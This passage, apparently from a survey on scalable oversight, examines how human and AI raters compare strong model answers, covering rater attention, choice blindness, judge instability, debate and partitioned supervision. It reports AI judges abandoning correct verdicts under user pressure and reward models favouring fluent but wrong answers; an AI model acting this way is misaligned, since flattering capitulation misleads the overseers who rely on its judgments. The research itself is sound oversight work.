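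A few votes can't settle this. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 616, and showing that the true win rate lies between 45% and 55% takes even more. If the answers really are equal, and the test has the same error rates as before, it takes

votes = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

That is far too many votes to collect on a single pair, but developers could pool votes across pairs that differ in the same way. For example, they could collect one vote on each of 860 pairs of medical answers in which one answer recommends urgent imaging and the other doesn't.

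Votes would still measure only what raters prefer, and raters can consistently prefer hedging or a famous name. Developers could check for this by rewriting an answer several times without changing its content and scoring each version. If those scores differ by as much as the score changes when the imaging advice is removed, a gap of that size isn't evidence of a real difference. Where possible, developers should also compare the scores with an outcome that doesn't depend on taste, such as whether a program works.

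The most direct test would be to train three copies of a language model with different rewards for the strong answers. The first would be trained on the original scores, the second on the same scores shuffled at random among the strong answers to each prompt, and the third on the average score of those answers. Shuffling keeps the spread of the scores the same, so any advantage of the first model over the second would come from the order of the scores. If the first model did no better than the third on an independent measure of quality, at the same KL divergence, the finer ranking would have added nothing useful.

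## Whether raters can still tell strong answers apart

When raters split almost evenly between two strong answers, the answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that raters don't notice. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers similar scores in either case.

### Close answers and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates the two cases by adding two terms to the formula:

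log odds of winning = default + attention × true gap

The true gap is the difference a rater would find after considering everything relevant. Attention measures how strongly votes depend on that gap. It is 1 in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0 if raters miss the gap entirely. The default is raters' tendency to favour one answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as its position or its confident tone. Attention is like the sensitivity that Xu, Tan and colleagues estimated for each judge, but it can also vary from pair to pair.

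Suppose a fourth answer about the wine stain, D, gives the same steps as B but recommends a biological detergent instead of a wool detergent. Biological detergents contain enzymes that break down proteins, including those in wool, so D could ruin the jumper. Raters who don't know this see two almost identical answers. If the true gap is 4 and attention is 0.1, B beats D by about 60 votes to 40, the same result as C against B.

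| | C and B | B and D, few raters know about enzymes | B and D, raters know about enzymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attention | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Better answer wins | 60% | 60% | 98% |
| Information about the gap in one vote | 0.24 | 0.0024 | 0.018 |
| Votes needed to establish the order | about 150 | about 150 | about 5 |

The information in the fourth row comes from

information = attention² × p(1 − p)

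Fisher information depends on the square of attention. A small change in the true gap changes the log odds by that amount multiplied by attention, and Fisher information averages the squares of the resulting changes in log likelihood. At the same win rate, cutting attention to a tenth cuts the information to a hundredth.

Xing also proves a lower limit on the number of votes. Suppose a developer knows the size of the gap and the attention, there is no default, and the only question is which answer is ahead. To keep the chance of a wrong conclusion below e, any method needs at least

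votes ≥ 4(1 − 2e)² / (attention² × gap²)

When e is 5%, this is about 20 votes for B and D. A realistic test needs more votes, but halving the attention still quadruples the number required.

In practice, nobody knows the raters' level of attention. A 60–40 split fits a gap of 0.4 with full attention, a gap of 4 with attention of 0.1, or no gap with a default of 0.4. Collecting more votes gives a more precise estimate of the log odds but doesn't show which explanation is right. Xing proves that if the default can differ from pair to pair, any set of rewards fits any set of votes. A larger reward model can't solve this. A developer needs either another kind of evidence or a defensible assumption about attention, for example that it is the same for all pairs of a certain type.

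Uneven attention can put answers in the wrong order even when the majority picks the better answer in every pair. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The best answer beats each of the others by only 60 votes to 40, because its advantages are hard to see, while the middle answer beats the worst by 88 to 12. The middle answer has 128 wins and the best has 120, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks the middle answer first.

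Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena. If a single score for each language model explained the results, the log odds around any loop of models would add up to zero. Across 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the squared log odds did not fit any set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with only random noise. Chance would produce a share that large less than 1% of the time. Uneven attention could explain the result, but so could the mix of prompts and of voters with different tastes. The result was also weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

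A second data set is more direct because the true gap between the two options is known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The log odds of a correct choice rose with the gap for everyone, but six times as steeply for the most sensitive person as for the least sensitive. For small gaps, a choice by the most sensitive person therefore carries about 36 times as much information. A single choice contained 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was.

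Xing suggests recording response times to tell close pairs from pairs whose gap is hidden, since the times contained 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap. That may not work for B and D. Raters could see everything that mattered about the bars on the screen, but a rater who has never heard of enzymes in detergent would probably take as long over B and D as over a real tie.

### How hidden differences affect the remedies

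A developer who selects close pairs will also select many whose real difference is hidden from raters. A reward model trained on ordinary votes predicts a small gap between B and D, so a selection rule based on p(1 − p) scores the pair as highly informative. But with attention at 0.1, the information in one vote is at most 0.0025, about the same as for a clear-cut pair with a true gap of 6. The pair may still be the most valuable in the pool, but only if someone first finds a rater who can see the difference.

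Filtering for clear-cut pairs avoids most of these votes, but the model then never learns about enzymes. Filtering also fails when the default is strong. If a more confident tone adds a default of 2 in D's favour, D beats B 83% of the time. The pair then looks clear-cut, and collecting more votes makes the wrong conclusion seem more certain.

Graded judgments have the same limit, because raters can only grade what they notice. Most would mark one of B and D "slightly better" or declare a tie. A loss function that shrinks the predicted gap on ties would then train the model to treat a ruined jumper as no worse than a clean one. Asking raters which of two preferences is stronger, as Chittepu and colleagues do, doesn't help either, because raters would rank B's advantage over D among the weakest.

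Comparing strong answers directly saves votes only if raters can see the differences between them. Strong answers rarely contain obvious mistakes, so raters are more likely to need specialist knowledge or a long check to tell them apart.

### How stable verdicts are

Developers noticed early that good answers were harder to rank. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward models were less accurate when both answers had high scores, and that accuracy fell further as the scores rose. The paper gives three possible reasons: telling strong answers apart may take more skill, the training data contained few excellent answers, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. Only the first concerns a limit on what a rater or model can recognise, and the experiment couldn't separate its effect from those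 of the other two.

The same reward models were also confidently wrong about a few pairs whose difference was hard to spot. In the worst case, one answer admitted not knowing how US presidential elections work, while the other explained them fluently but gave the wrong number of electors needed to win. The reward models scored the second much higher. Anthropic responded by collecting new comparisons from its latest models and retraining, roughly every week for five weeks. This supplies more examples of good answers, but it doesn't help raters who miss such errors.

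People can also lose track of which answer they preferred. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, participants saw the answer they had picked on a new page and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person, who had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus, was shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information".

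This effect, called choice blindness, doesn't mean the original choices were arbitrary. The page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember the text to notice the swap, and ordinary labelling doesn't involve swaps. The answers also came from Anthropic's 2022 collection and weren't especially strong. It is more worrying that the participants agreed with the collection's existing labels on only 56.1% of the pairs.

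Another of Wu's experiments suggests that votes on close pairs do contain information. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in the same collection and trained reward models on the result. The models learned almost nothing when the reversed labels were on the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps, but reversing those with the largest gaps did much less damage. If the votes on close pairs had been random, reversing them should have made little difference.

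AI judges have a different weakness: they often change their choice when someone argues against it. Wu calmly told 15 of them that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. Some apparently relied on the reasons they had written earlier. When DeepSeek-R1 had given only its choice, it went along with the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. When the experimenter instead argued that the other answer was much better, the median judge switched 91.4% of the time.

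For each of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small judges (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini) compared the same two good answers 50 times each. On average, they went against their own majority in 13.6% of verdicts. The rate was 2.9% on the 14 most stable questions and 23.6% on the other 15, most of which involved coding, writing or reasoning.

On average, a majority of 11 verdicts was enough to match the 50-verdict result 95% of the time, but on the unstable questions even 50 were not enough. Using the least random setting cut the rate of minority verdicts to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. The two judges' majorities agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed 5 of 20 majorities. Both judges came from one company, and stronger judges may do better.

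### Why more judges may not help

A developer could use many different judges instead of asking one repeatedly. That helps less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. When every two judges' errors have the same correlation, n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

independent ones. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a correlation of 0.60 between the questions that Claude Sonnet and Gemini got right. At that level, a hundred judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

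Two other studies found that AI judges agree with each other more than with people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two frontier models from different companies gave 67 of 90 items the same label, an agreement of 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between a non-expert and a professional annotation team was only 0.17, so neither the models' agreement nor the human labels can show that the models were right. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports, on its own scale, that agreement rose from 0.056 between two models from 2024 to 0.178 between two from 2026, while agreement between two human readers was 0.040. A panel of new models may therefore look more reliable than a panel of old ones without being any closer to what readers think.

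People still catch mistakes that AI judges miss. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always trusting whichever was right would have given 78.0%. None of the methods they tried for deciding whom to trust consistently came close to that. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. The researchers chose tasks because models found them hard, so the figures don't show how often raters outperform AI in general.

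Experts can still judge frontier models in some fields. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts ranked models' answers to questions faced by European executives, and five measures based on their evaluations mostly put the models in the same order. By the experts' standards, even the best models solved barely more than half of the easiest questions, and answers written by other experts did much better. Experts also notice things that AI judges miss without expert guidance. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), an AI judge with expert guidance checked the sources in model answers, and its agreement with experts about which sources were bad was 0.79. The judges that two coding agents designed from examples reached 0.03 and 0.30.

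Noticing a mistake doesn't always change an expert's verdict. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings about as often after seeing a correct assessment (17%) as after seeing one with a planted error (21%).

### Pointing out what raters missed

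If the main problem is that raters miss a difference, a critic could point it out, for example by telling them that the enzymes in D's detergent digest wool. If that raised their attention from 0.1 to 0.5, B would win 88% of the votes instead of 60%, and establishing the order would take about 8 votes instead of 150. But a critic can also change the default, since a persuasive objection to a perfectly good answer can move votes without providing any information about the true gap.

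Shi and colleagues' tests of two kinds of AI assistance illustrate the risk. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller tasks and filled in most of the answers. For each kind of help, the table compares the accuracy of groups of three raters with that of the model that helped them.

| | Without help | With Sonnet's candidates | Without help | With Gemini's subtasks |
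|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Raters became more accurate on questions that the model alone got right, by 7.3 and 11.5 points, so the drop doesn't show in the overall averages. In a test of detecting lies, when Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another was correct, raters who chose one of the candidates picked the correct one only 11% of the time. That is worse than random guessing, even though the candidates were in random order and the raters didn't know which one Sonnet favoured. The justifications seem to have passed Sonnet's mistakes on to the raters. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment on the effect of assistance, but the drop is large and similar for both methods.

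Written critiques can make raters agree for the same reason. In a small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread alone can't show whether the critique helped everyone see the same strengths and weaknesses or drew everyone's attention to the same few points.

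Some critiques do find real problems that people overlooked. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, and some credited the AI with good points that the human reviewers had missed. But this kind of check is limited because the scientists sometimes judged criticisms outside their expertise. One wrote of a criticism, "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable."

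A critic also has to find the flaw. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) describes tests of AI models on economics papers with errors in their proofs. The models initially endorsed incorrect proofs and did not find some of the errors unaided, but they followed the argument well once a person pointed to the suspicious step. These results are from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

### Debate for weak judges

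*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak judge assess a stronger model's work. In each debate, one copy of the strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy, the critic, decided whether the solution was right and argued for that view. The judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

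The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns of the table show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
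|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the arguments instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more, or whether both come with more capable models. A simpler prompt cut the first gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

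Where debate worked, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. This helps training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat the mistake. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts, so a single independent critique could give a developer most of the benefit.

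Elasky and colleagues used no human judges and didn't train a model on the resulting verdicts. The tasks also had definite right answers, and a critic could point to a specific input on which a program failed. An objection to an essay or a business plan is harder to check, and a judge who can't test it may simply accept it. Wu found that most judges abandon their choice under pressure, which is a reason for caution with such tasks.

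### Dividing the judgment among specialists

Sometimes no single person knows enough to compare two answers, but several people can each judge a part. For B and D, a textile chemist could check whether either method would damage wool, and someone else could judge how well each removes the stain.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, developed a formal version for multiple-choice questions. Each option belongs to one specialist's field, as when a cardiologist can say that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing the right diagnosis. For every question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks only whether that specialist's option is correct. Most answers rule out a single option. If there are K options, and the AI system avoids the ruled-out option on a share q of these questions, then

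estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 90%, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The correction is necessary because a wrong answer also avoids the ruled-out option most of the time.

Ruling out one option provides less information than naming the right one, so the developer needs more labels. For the same precision, the number grows by a factor of

1 + (K − 2) / accuracy

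This is about 3.9 for four options and an accuracy of 70%, but 71 for 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. A test on Japanese financial reports had 16 industries and an accuracy near 20%, so its estimates were very imprecise. On medical abstracts, the method estimated an accuracy of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% estimated from ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI workflows, and the workflows it found outperformed several designed by hand.

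The experiments simulated specialists using labels generated from the answer keys, so the specialists were always right. Real ones would sometimes be wrong or unsure, and their fields would overlap. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which two open-ended answers don't provide. A developer could ask specialists about separate parts of an answer, but someone would still have to decide how much each part matters.

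### When a program can check the answer

Some answers can be checked without raters. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, and a test suite can run a program and compare its output with the expected result. A person still has to check that the formal statement or the tests express what was intended. While studying debate transcripts, Elasky and colleagues found tests in the coding benchmark BigCodeBench that didn't match the written instructions, and built a corrected version.

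Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check. The organisers of a research-level mathematics competition tested an AI-assisted grading process in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026). For solutions that included code, the process accepted fewer wrong solutions and, across all models combined, also rejected fewer correct ones. For ordinary-language proofs, it accepted fewer wrong proofs but rejected more correct ones, so its overall agreement with the reference grades did not improve. Even for a formal proof, a checker can't determine which of two correct versions is easier to understand, so a developer who wants clear proofs still has to ask someone to compare them.
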